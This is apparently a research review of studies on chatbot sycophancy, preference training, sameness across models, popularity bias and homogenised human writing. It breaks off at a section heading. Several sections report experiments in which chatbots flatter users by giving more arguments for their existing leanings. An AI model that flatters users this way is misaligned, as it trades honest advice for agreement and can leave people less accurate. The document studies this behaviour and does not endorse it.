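The result for the standard model is the main difficulty for the sycophancy view, although it comes from brief conversations and doesn't rule out a small effect or one that builds up over months. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* presents a further difficulty. Its 2026 experiment included people who had no chat, and found that advice from a measurably sycophantic model made people's choices less polarised.

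## The view that users converge because they learn something

The simplest explanation for that result is that the advice was informative. Accurate information could make people's views more alike even if the chatbot also flatters them. On this view, convergence can be beneficial if people also end up closer to the right answer.

### Advice that flattered and still narrowed the gap

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, drawn from 30 that social scientists often study. Some had a correct answer, such as working out how much tax someone owes. Others depended on people's preferences, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

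Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with a more sycophantic one given an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted about three minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Participants then made their final choice, which usually affected their pay.

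The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought opposed groups closer together. Without a chat, people who leaned towards a high choice ended up 1.03 standard deviations from those who leaned towards a low one. The ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although only ten of those results were at least marginally significant on their own.

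Part of this convergence may be an artefact. Three tasks offered only two options, so anyone who changed their answer had to switch to the other side. A chat that merely confused people would therefore make the groups look more alike. When the researchers used people's confidence instead of their choices on those three tasks, the overall effect fell to 0.14 but remained statistically significant.

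The table compares the two chatbots. Apart from the share of arguments, the figures are changes relative to no chat, in standard deviations.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on the user's side | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap in confidence about which side was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Error on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

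Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed nearly all of the convergence but didn't push the groups' choices apart. It did push their confidence apart, which partly supports the sycophancy view. It may also have reduced what people learned. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the ordinary chatbot still reduced errors by 0.12, while the more sycophantic one reduced them by only 0.04, which was no longer statistically significant.

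Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% of them wrongly predicted that the advice would push the groups apart instead of bringing them together. The experts had just been given an explanation of sycophancy in the survey, which may have made them more likely to choose that answer.

The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The ordinary chatbot was more sycophantic than about three-quarters of them, and the study's other chatbot was more sycophantic than all of them. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and sycophancy had not trended upward since 2024. This comparison used only first replies, so it doesn't cover long conversations or chatbots that remember their users.

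Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. A developer who trained on these ratings would have little reason to make the model more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues' participants did prefer a chatbot that endorsed their actions, but the alternative was one that disapproved. Perhaps people enjoy agreement up to a point, and current models have already reached it.

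### How slanted advice can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and allow for it. Suppose two people each have $1,000 to invest, and one is inclined to put $700 in shares and the other $300. A chatbot whose honest advice would be $500 moves its recommendation $100 towards each user's view, so it recommends $600 to the first and $400 to the second. If the users know about this adjustment, they correct for it and both infer that the honest advice is $500. If each then moves halfway towards $500, they choose $600 and $400, and the gap between them falls from $400 to $200.

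A chatbot that shades its advice by $300 would recommend $800 and $200. Users who still allow for only $100 of shading would interpret these as $700 and $300, which is what they already thought, so they wouldn't change their minds. This is roughly what happened with the more sycophantic chatbot.

However, convergence doesn't prove that people discount flattery. If the two investors took the first chatbot's advice at face value, they would move halfway towards $600 and $400 and end up at $650 and $350. The gap would still shrink, though only to $300.

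Better evidence for discounting comes from people's experience with AI. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest, as expected if regular users have learned how much chatbots flatter. But regular users also found the chats more useful, so they may instead have given the advice more weight. Discounting also fits poorly with the experiments on gun control and other political topics, in which participants regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

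The evidence that people learned something is stronger. The groups converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. On tasks with a correct answer, they also converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. The length of the chat made no difference, which counts against the idea that people just needed time to think. These are correlations, though, and users influenced what the chatbot told them.

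Most of the tasks also had little to do with politics. On tasks involving moral or social concerns, the gap narrowed by only 0.07, which was not statistically significant, although this narrowing also didn't differ significantly from that on the other tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have a stronger effect when people's identities are involved.

### Do chatbots pull people towards the centre?

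The journalist John Burn-Murdoch made a similar argument about politics in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026). He wrote that social media over-represents the radical left and right, but found that chatbots nudged people towards moderate positions closer to those of experts. According to the summary in Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, he reasoned that AI companies compete to offer accurate tools and can face liability for harmful content.

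He had chatbots discuss 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans, with users simulated by language models. Half of these users had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. On average, all the chatbots drew hardliners on both sides away from the extremes, even when they had information about the user's politics. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism.

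But nobody measured a real person's opinion. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each simulated user's final opinion with fixed weights:

final opinion = 0.8 × starting opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Under this formula, two users converge whenever the chatbot's answers to them are closer together than their starting opinions. If users at 0 and 10 on a ten-point scale get answers of 3 and 7, they move to 0.6 and 9.4, even though each answer leaned toward the user's own side. The formula leaves out users who ignore the chatbot or react against it. Burn-Murdoch cited a persuasion experiment to support the formula, but Rosen-Birch objects that the chatbots in the experiment were told to change people's minds and that its results don't justify a universal 20% shift.

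The simulated users are another weak point. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested how well 18 models predicted individuals' answers to the same election survey. The models varied widely, did poorly on subgroups and were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

Bisbee and colleagues, who also used simulated users, found that chatbots move towards the user's opinion. This finding and Burn-Murdoch's can both be true, though they look like opposites. If a chatbot would normally answer 5 but gives 7 to a user at 10, it has moved towards the user but is still more moderate. Burn-Murdoch's analysis is therefore useful evidence that chatbots give hardliners answers less extreme than their own views. It can't show whether real people would move, or how far.

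### Learning without converging

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares how chatbots and deliberative polls influence real people's opinions. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answer a survey, read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree, then answer the survey again. The change in their answers suggests what the public would think if it had time to study the issues.

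The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. They asked 4,088 people to discuss one set of proposals with one of six chatbots, except for a control group, who chatted about travel. The average opinion on each proposal tended to shift in the same direction as it had after citizens deliberated, but the control group showed no sign of this. The six chatbots had very similar effects.

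If the deliberative polls reflect informed judgment, these shifts look like learning, but the participants didn't converge. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 in the polls but almost didn't change after the chatbot conversations.

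The rise in spread didn't differ significantly from the change in the control group, so it isn't good evidence that chatbots polarise people. But the results show that average opinion can move as it does among well-informed citizens while people disagree as much as before. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that sycophancy may have prevented convergence, since a chatbot is more likely to tell users what they want to hear than a citizen with opposing views is.

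It is unclear why the gap narrowed in only one of the two experiments. People may hold firmer views on taxes or voting rules than on how many counting tasks to do for 25 cents each, and facts may settle fewer of their political disagreements.

### When the source is accurate

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), Proma, Pate and colleagues asked 1,265 people, around the time of the 2024 US presidential election, to rate how far they believed true and false statements on topics such as immigration and inflation. Participants then saw either three other participants' responses, or two responses and a message from a bot tailored to them, and could revise their ratings. On a five-point scale, people who saw the bot's message moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 points for those who saw only other participants'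 responses.

The researchers had told the bot which statements were true and given it a database of news articles. The result therefore shows that people will follow an accurate source, but it does not show that an ordinary chatbot would be accurate.

Participants also chose whose responses to keep following, and 70% of those who saw the bot followed it at least once. Proma and colleagues report that these people also followed more accurate humans, with an average error of 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.02 in the control group. But the calculation is biased towards the bot group because it leaves out the most accurate source each person followed, which was the bot for those who followed it and the most accurate human peer for those in the control group. If the available peers had errors of 1, 2 and 3, a control participant who followed all three would score 2.5, while someone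 who followed the bot and two of these peers at random would score 2 on average. Much of the reported difference could therefore come from this omission.

Other experiments suggest that chatbots can inform voters without being told the answers. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a chatbot with access to the official guide to the November 2024 referendums or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved voters' answers to in-depth questions. The UK AI Security Institute found that chatbots increased political knowledge by about as much as searching the web did.

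The comparison with web search matters because many people who don't ask a chatbot will look things up elsewhere. Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatting with getting no advice, so a few minutes of searching might have narrowed the gap just as much.

People can also change their minds without learning anything true. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people talked to chatbots about politics. Answers containing many factual claims shifted opinions whether or not the claims were accurate.

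### What a group loses when errors are shared

Even if a chatbot makes each person more accurate, it can make a group less accurate. Averaging many people's estimates works well because some guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If everyone relies on the same source, they also share its mistakes, which don't cancel. For n people whose individual errors average zero and have variance σ², the variance of the group's average is

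Independent errors: σ² / n

Errors with correlation ρ: σ² / n + (1 − 1/n) · ρσ²

Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity and each is typically off by 10, so σ² is 100. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average is 1, and the average is typically off by 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is about 20.8 and the average is typically off by 4.6, about as far off as the average of five independent people. Asking more people would hardly help, because the second term doesn't shrink.

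Now suppose a chatbot halves everyone's typical error to 5 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5. The variance of the average is then about 12.6, so the average is typically off by about 3.6. Each person is twice as accurate as the people with independent errors, but the group's average is more than three times as far off. Someone using the chatbot to estimate their own tax is better off, but an organisation that averages many people's forecasts may be worse off.

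Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot reduced individual errors, but this doesn't show whether it improved the group's average. The Zurich students who saw one another's estimates became more alike without the group becoming much more accurate, but they had only each other's guesses, whereas a chatbot can bring in new information. Even without a chatbot, people's errors are rarely independent, because many people share the same misconceptions. A chatbot that corrects a common misconception could improve both the individual estimates and the average. Whether the average improves depends on whether the chatbot removes more shared error than it adds.

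Experts can share errors too, so moving towards expert opinion doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, experts forecast the results of Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment task by task. On average, they predicted that the gap would widen by 0.08 standard deviations, but it narrowed by 0.14 on the comparable measure. Averaging the forecasts didn't correct the mistake because most of the experts had erred in the same direction. If a chatbot repeated a mistaken consensus like this to millions of users, their beliefs would become more similar but less accurate.

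### Questions without a correct answer

Of the 30 decision tasks, 23 had no objectively correct answer. People converged on these too, and the chats made them more certain that they had made the best decision for themselves. The more sycophantic chatbot increased that certainty even more, so it isn't evidence of better judgment.

Some of the convergence may still have come from learning. In one task, three people could each put money into a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.2 and divided equally. The chatbot told one participant that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the person who gave it. If two people care equally about the group but one has misunderstood the payoffs, learning this could give that person good reason to choose more like the other.

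But two people can both understand the payoffs perfectly and still choose differently if one cares mostly about the group and the other mostly about their own earnings. If a chatbot brings their choices together, it may have changed what they value, or convinced them that most people would choose differently. Neither would make their choices more accurate. In politics, too, two people can agree on what rent control does and still disagree about whether current tenants or newcomers matter more.

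Researchers could test whether learning explains the convergence by measuring people's values before the chat. If people only learn facts, those who care more about the group should still contribute more afterwards, and people's values should explain more of the remaining disagreement. If the chatbot changes their values or pushes everyone towards the same answer, their earlier values should predict their choices less well.

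### What the ratings contributed

None of these studies isolates the effect of training on ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann used finished chat models, as did Hewitt and colleagues. The facts that helped people could therefore have come from the web text used to train the base model, and the later training stages could have taught it to explain them clearly. Comparing the more sycophantic chatbot with the ordinary one doesn't isolate the effect of ratings either, because the two differed only in their instructions.

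Researchers could test this directly by repeating the decision experiment with versions of one model from just before and just after preference training on human ratings. The later version should narrow the gap less if training mainly taught the model to agree with users, but narrow it more and reduce people's errors if training mainly taught it to give accurate and useful explanations. Either result is plausible, since raters in HH-RLHF favoured both truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs.

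## Whether sameness across models and a preference for popular items come from ratings

If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give much the same answers, they can make their users more alike than if their answers differed, because people who use different chatbots, or switch between them, still read similar things. Similar ratings at each company could cause this sameness, but so could the web text that all developers use, or training new models on older models' answers. Models also favour famous brands and books, and either ratings or web text could explain why.

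### How alike different models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 user requests to a chatbot, each with many good answers. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, took 50 answers per request from each model, and measured embedding similarity (1 minus embedding distance). A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Some models also used identical wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

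These figures are much higher than the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using the original models' answers, they measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as the metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas.

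Some repetition within models remains under this stricter test. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs from the same model in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The figures for different models are weaker evidence of sameness, because the lowest, 0.71, is about what two unrelated ideas would score.

Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. The share was 90.2% in answers from 43 of the models in the original study. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. It is hard to say whether the models are narrower than their sources without knowing how often people today would choose a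 river. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Models also differ more in how they say things than in what they say. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, using the formula

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

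where D_intra is the average distance between one model's answers to a request, D_inter is the distance between different models' answers to it, and D_random is the distance between answers drawn at random from the whole collection. N is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. It was 0.91 for embeddings, 0.34 for a measure of shared wording, and only about 0.1 for the way answers open and close.

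The 0.91 partly reflects the same easy comparison, because randomly drawn answers usually respond to different requests. Answers from different models were still 74% further apart in embedding distance than answers from the same model (0.176 versus 0.101).

### Whether models are becoming more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models were asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average embedding distance between those from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, meaning they became more alike. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that newer models were closer to those of other families, although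 its sample of 32 included GPT-2, a very early model that was far from all the others.

Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues studied 15 open models released from 2024 to 2026 and found that the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but the distance measured by comparing content sentence by sentence rose by 9.6%. People's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing correlated more strongly with the sentence-level measure (0.61) than with whole-answer embeddings (0.42). The models may therefore be converging on broad themes while differing more in the details. Each model also became more repetitive on most measures.

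Patel and colleagues' data barely reach the second half of 2026, so they can't show whether the trend has continued. They also can't show what caused it, because newer models differ from older ones in both their training data and their preference training.

Newer models gave a wider range of facts than older ones in every family Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested except Qwen. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, they asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated the effective number of distinct claims per topic. GPT-5 had the widest range, averaging 2,621 distinct claims, but the top 40 Google results for a topic averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more.

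This is consistent with the evidence of repetition, because a model can give the same answer to one request every time and still bring up different facts when people word their requests differently. Even so, *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports that leading models often give only a few standard answers when many are valid.

Some of Wright and colleagues' results are hard to attribute to ratings. Larger models stated a narrower range of claims than smaller ones, although developers usually give both similar preference training. The researchers suspect that larger models memorise more of their training text and so keep returning to the same facts. Giving models search results raised the average number of distinct claims from about 940 to about 1,600. On topics specific to a country, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly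 more than the local-language version for five of eight countries, though all the questions were in English.

### What base models already share

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) ran the most direct test of whether shared training text is enough to make models alike. They gave three base models the start of a metaphor to complete, preceded by "Sure! Happy to help." so that the text looked like a chatbot's reply. The table shows each model's most common comparison and how often it appeared in 100 attempts.

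| | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

All three models had the same favourites for doubt and language, but not for nostalgia. Without the chatbot phrase, the answers were more varied, and Llama compared time to things such as a rubber band and a worm. A base model can therefore produce unusual answers, but it gives its favourites more often when the text resembles a chatbot's reply.

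Fortier and colleagues also tested whether example answers could give a model new favourites. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors about other topics, then added one metaphor for each of the five test topics. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers. When it used the model's sixth choice, that comparison appeared in 1% to 12%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, although repeating it five to seven times did.

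This is good evidence that ratings aren't necessary for models to share favourites, at least in metaphors. But human ratings may still have had an indirect influence. Developers trained all three base models after ChatGPT's release, when the web contained chatbot answers. An opening like "Sure! Happy to help." may lead a model to imitate them. Testing a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would help rule this out.

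### How similar ratings could make models converge

Even if models start with different favourites, similar raters could bring them together. Suppose two companies' models can describe time as either a river or a thief. Before preference training, the first says "river" 30% of the time and the second 70%. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best model gives these results:

| | First model says "river" | Second model says "river" |
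|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30% | 70% |
| 60% of raters at both companies prefer "river" | 96% | 99% |
| 60% prefer "river" at the first company and "thief" at the second | 96% | 4% |

In both cases, each model becomes more repetitive, but the two models become alike only if their raters share preferences. If the raters have opposite preferences, preference training makes the models less alike. Pooling ratings can thus explain why one model repeats itself, but it can explain why all models give the same answers only if raters at different companies share preferences.

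Ratings might make models more alike and more likely to favour popular items, partly because of typicality bias, which is people's preference for familiar text. If people everywhere have this bias, and every base model has learned what is familiar from similar web pages, then ratings would strengthen tendencies the models already share. Raters may also have similar backgrounds or follow similar instructions, but companies publish little about either.

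Qiu and colleagues found some evidence that preference training makes models more alike. They compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. DPO reduced the distance by about a third, and the models also became more alike in their sentences and wording. Differences in formatting and in opening and closing phrases mostly persisted or grew.

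That seems to conflict with Fortier and colleagues, who studied the same two families and found that DPO changed little. But they measured how similar one model's answers were to each other, and those were already similar after fine-tuning. If one model says "river" nine times in ten and another says "thief" nine times in ten, preference training could switch the second to "river". That would sharply reduce the distance between the models without making either more repetitive.

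The Allen Institute for AI developed both models in this comparison, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and much of their preference data came from other models' answers and judgments. The two models may have converged because they learned from similar data, not because people in general like the same answers. The result shows that preference training can make two models more alike, but not that human raters at separate companies have that effect.

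A cleaner test would train each of two base models separately on each of two groups' ratings, producing four models. If models trained on the same group's ratings ended up more alike than models with the same base, the result would show that the choice of raters matters more than the original training text.

### What reward models miss

Reward models might also introduce preferences that raters don't have. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to their open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. They compared these judgments with scores from six highly ranked reward models. The scores tracked people's ratings less well when people disagreed or liked the answers about equally.

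If a reward model gives two equally popular answers different scores, training will favour one of them even though raters had no preference. But some of the weaker agreement is expected, because small differences in quality are harder to detect. If quality and a reward model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality. Among answers whose quality varies half as much, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the reward model is no less accurate. These errors would make different companies' models alike only if the companies' reward models made the same mistakes.

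### Learning from other models

A model trained to imitate another model's answers can pick up that model's habits, even if the two weren't trained on the same people's ratings or the same web pages. Developers of open models such as Olmo 3 train them this way. Jiang and colleagues suggest that text from other models may explain some of the overlaps they found, but they couldn't check this because companies keep their training data private.

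Fortier and colleagues' sandwich experiment suggests that a few borrowed answers wouldn't change a model's favourites much. But developers may use millions, and in the experiment, repetition could establish even an implausible comparison. Borrowing could also spread the effects of one company's ratings to other companies' models.

### When famous names win

Preferring popular items is different from giving similar answers, since two models might recommend the same obscure films. To test for popularity bias, researchers need to compare famous and less famous items of similar quality.

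Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, did this with skincare products. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of one well-known brand and nine invented ones, all with the same price, ratings and description. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But in comparisons between two products, they chose the invented brand half the time when its customer rating was about 0.075 stars higher, and about 97% of the time when its details were clearly better. Across all conditions, brand explained 1.2% of the variation in the models' rankings, while price, ratings and reviews explained 82.4%.

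Fame therefore mostly served as a tie-breaker. That can be sensible, because a shopper who knows nothing else about two products might also trust the familiar name. Chu and Hou had no human shoppers for comparison, so they can't say whether the models rely on brands more than people do. The strength of the preference also varied by model. When the invented brand had the smallest advantage in customer ratings, it won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. All three models were presumably trained on online text about the real brands, so other parts of their training may affect how much weight they give to a familiar name.

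Popular wrong answers can mislead models too. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 67.3% of questions correctly when the right answer was the most popular option, but 58.7% when it was the least popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. Some smaller models showed almost no difference, such as Llama 3 8B, which scored 44.9% and 45.5%.

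Language models can still be less biased towards popular items than the systems they might replace. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) compared them with collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories chose. When recommending films, the language models usually favoured popular ones less, but they were also less accurate. Collaborative filtering probably favours popular films more because it learns directly from viewing records, in which those films appear far more often than others.

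### Shared tastes when fame is hidden

A model's preference can look like popularity bias even if the model has no information about what is popular. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 30 papers in each prompt, chosen at random from 120 real papers on one branch of machine learning, and asked it to write a short review or opinion piece citing at most ten. The models saw the real titles and abstracts, but the researchers invented the authors, changed the dates and hid the citation counts.

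Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic favoured many of the same papers. The most-cited tenth of papers received 23% to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the model had chosen at random. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration.

No model could see what others had chosen, as in Music Lab's independent condition, so visible popularity can't explain the pattern. The models might have recognised some of the titles or learned similar ideas about what a good paper looks like. Alemohammad and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

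Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices were no more concentrated than chance. This is some evidence against the idea that the models learned a taste people share. But one expert did 41 of the 53 prompts, and specialists choosing papers may have very different preferences from people who rate chatbot answers. The study also included no base models, so it can't show when the shared taste arose.

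### Popularity before and after preference training

Very few studies have measured popularity bias in the same model before and after preference training. The clearest comparison is of recommendations rather than ordinary chat. In *SPRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on records of which films or books people had chosen. They sorted 100 items into five groups by popularity and asked the model for recommendations without telling it anything about the user. The model slightly favoured the most popular group after supervised fine-tuning, and recommended almost nothing outside that group after DPO.

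Gao and colleagues explain this with a version of the formula for the best model:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (p(y|x) / q(y|x))^(1/β)

Here p is how often item y appears as the preferred item, and q is how often it appears as the rejected one. Developers of these systems usually take preferred items from people's histories and pick rejected ones at random. A film that twice as many people watched therefore appears twice as often as the preferred item but no more often as the rejected one. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the film's weight by 2^10, or 1,024.

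The bias depends heavily on how developers choose the rejected items. If they chose them in proportion to popularity, p and q would match and this source of bias would disappear. Chatbot raters read both answers before comparing them, so a famous film gains an advantage only if raters prefer answers that mention it, not simply because more people have seen it. The experiment shows that preference training can greatly amplify popularity, but it doesn't show that ratings of chatbot answers contain the same bias.

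In a comparison closer to chat, Abdallah and colleagues found the same correlation of −0.87 between correct answers and the popularity of the chosen option in Mistral-7B and in Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral with preference training. They conclude that preference training doesn't reduce popularity bias. But every wrong option in this test was more popular than the right one, so even random guessing would produce a strong negative correlation, and the measure could easily miss a real difference between the models. Zephyr's preference data also came from GPT-4's judgments, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of human ratings.

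Popularity bias can also arise without preference training. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses recommenders built on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. These recommenders predict a user's next choice from earlier ones, using a mechanism called attention to weight each earlier choice. The paper shows that attention can turn small differences in how often items appear in the data into much larger differences in how often the system recommends them. The analysis involves no raters, but it covers recommenders rather than chatbots.

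## Whether people who use models write more alike

Models that give similar answers don't necessarily make their users write alike, because writers can reject a model's suggestions. Most experiments on this question compare people who use a finished chat model with people who work alone, so they can't separate the effect of training on ratings from the effect of using a model at all. An experiment that also includes a group writing with a base model, which hasn't been trained on ratings, comes closer to separating them.

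### Essays written with a base model and with a feedback-tuned one

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to write essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with davinci (the base version of GPT-3) and one with text-davinci-003, a version of InstructGPT that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. This produced 100 essays of each kind. When writers working with a model pressed the Tab key, it suggested five ways to continue. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all.

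Writers used the two models about equally. They accepted around 70% of the suggestions, and the models supplied about a third of the text. To compare the essays' content, the researchers had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to a list of key points.

| | Alone | Base model | Feedback-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between essays on the same topic (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |
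| Similarity among the five suggestions (0 to 1) | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with the feedback-tuned model were 8% more similar to each other than those written alone. They were also significantly more similar than essays written with the base model, which didn't differ significantly from those written alone. The share of distinct key points depends on how alike two points must be to count as the same, but it was lowest for essays written with the feedback-tuned model under all four thresholds the researchers tried.

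The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' own text from the model's. The writers' own phrases and arguments were about equally varied with both models. The extra similarity came from the feedback-tuned model's text, which often repeated the wording of the essay question.

This comparison is the best evidence that training on ratings can make people's writing more alike, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The InstructGPT recipe also includes supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI released davinci in 2020 and text-davinci-003 in 2022, so the models may have differed in other ways. Adding a fourth group that used a model from just before preference training would separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. Researchers could now run this experiment with Olmo 3.

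### Better stories that are more alike

Later experiments have mostly studied finished chat models. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence adventure stories for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. The writers couldn't copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

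Readers rated stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group, and access to five brought it 0.72 points closer. These changes are small, but the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points.

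The stories also resembled the ideas their writers had received. Very different ideas would have led to very different stories, so the stories were probably alike because GPT-4's ideas for a given topic were more alike than the ideas people would have had by themselves. Asking for five ideas would then add only a little variety.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using the model but readers end up with a narrower range of stories. Similarly, in preference training, a rater who compares two answers to one prompt can judge which is better, but not whether the model has already given the same answer to many other people. Even careful ratings of individual answers therefore give a developer no direct information about variety across answers.

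The loss of variety extends beyond short stories. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity when people used AI. The conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) gives the average effect as d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random AI-assisted piece would resemble its group more than a random unaided piece resembles its own about 59% of the time. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, didn't explain the effect.

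Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. People may rely more on the model's suggestions when a problem limits what counts as a solution. In a few of the studies, people's work stayed more alike on new tasks after they stopped using the model. This would go beyond what Padmakumar and He found, since their writers' own text didn't change, but the evidence is preliminary.

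### When a model rewrites a finished text

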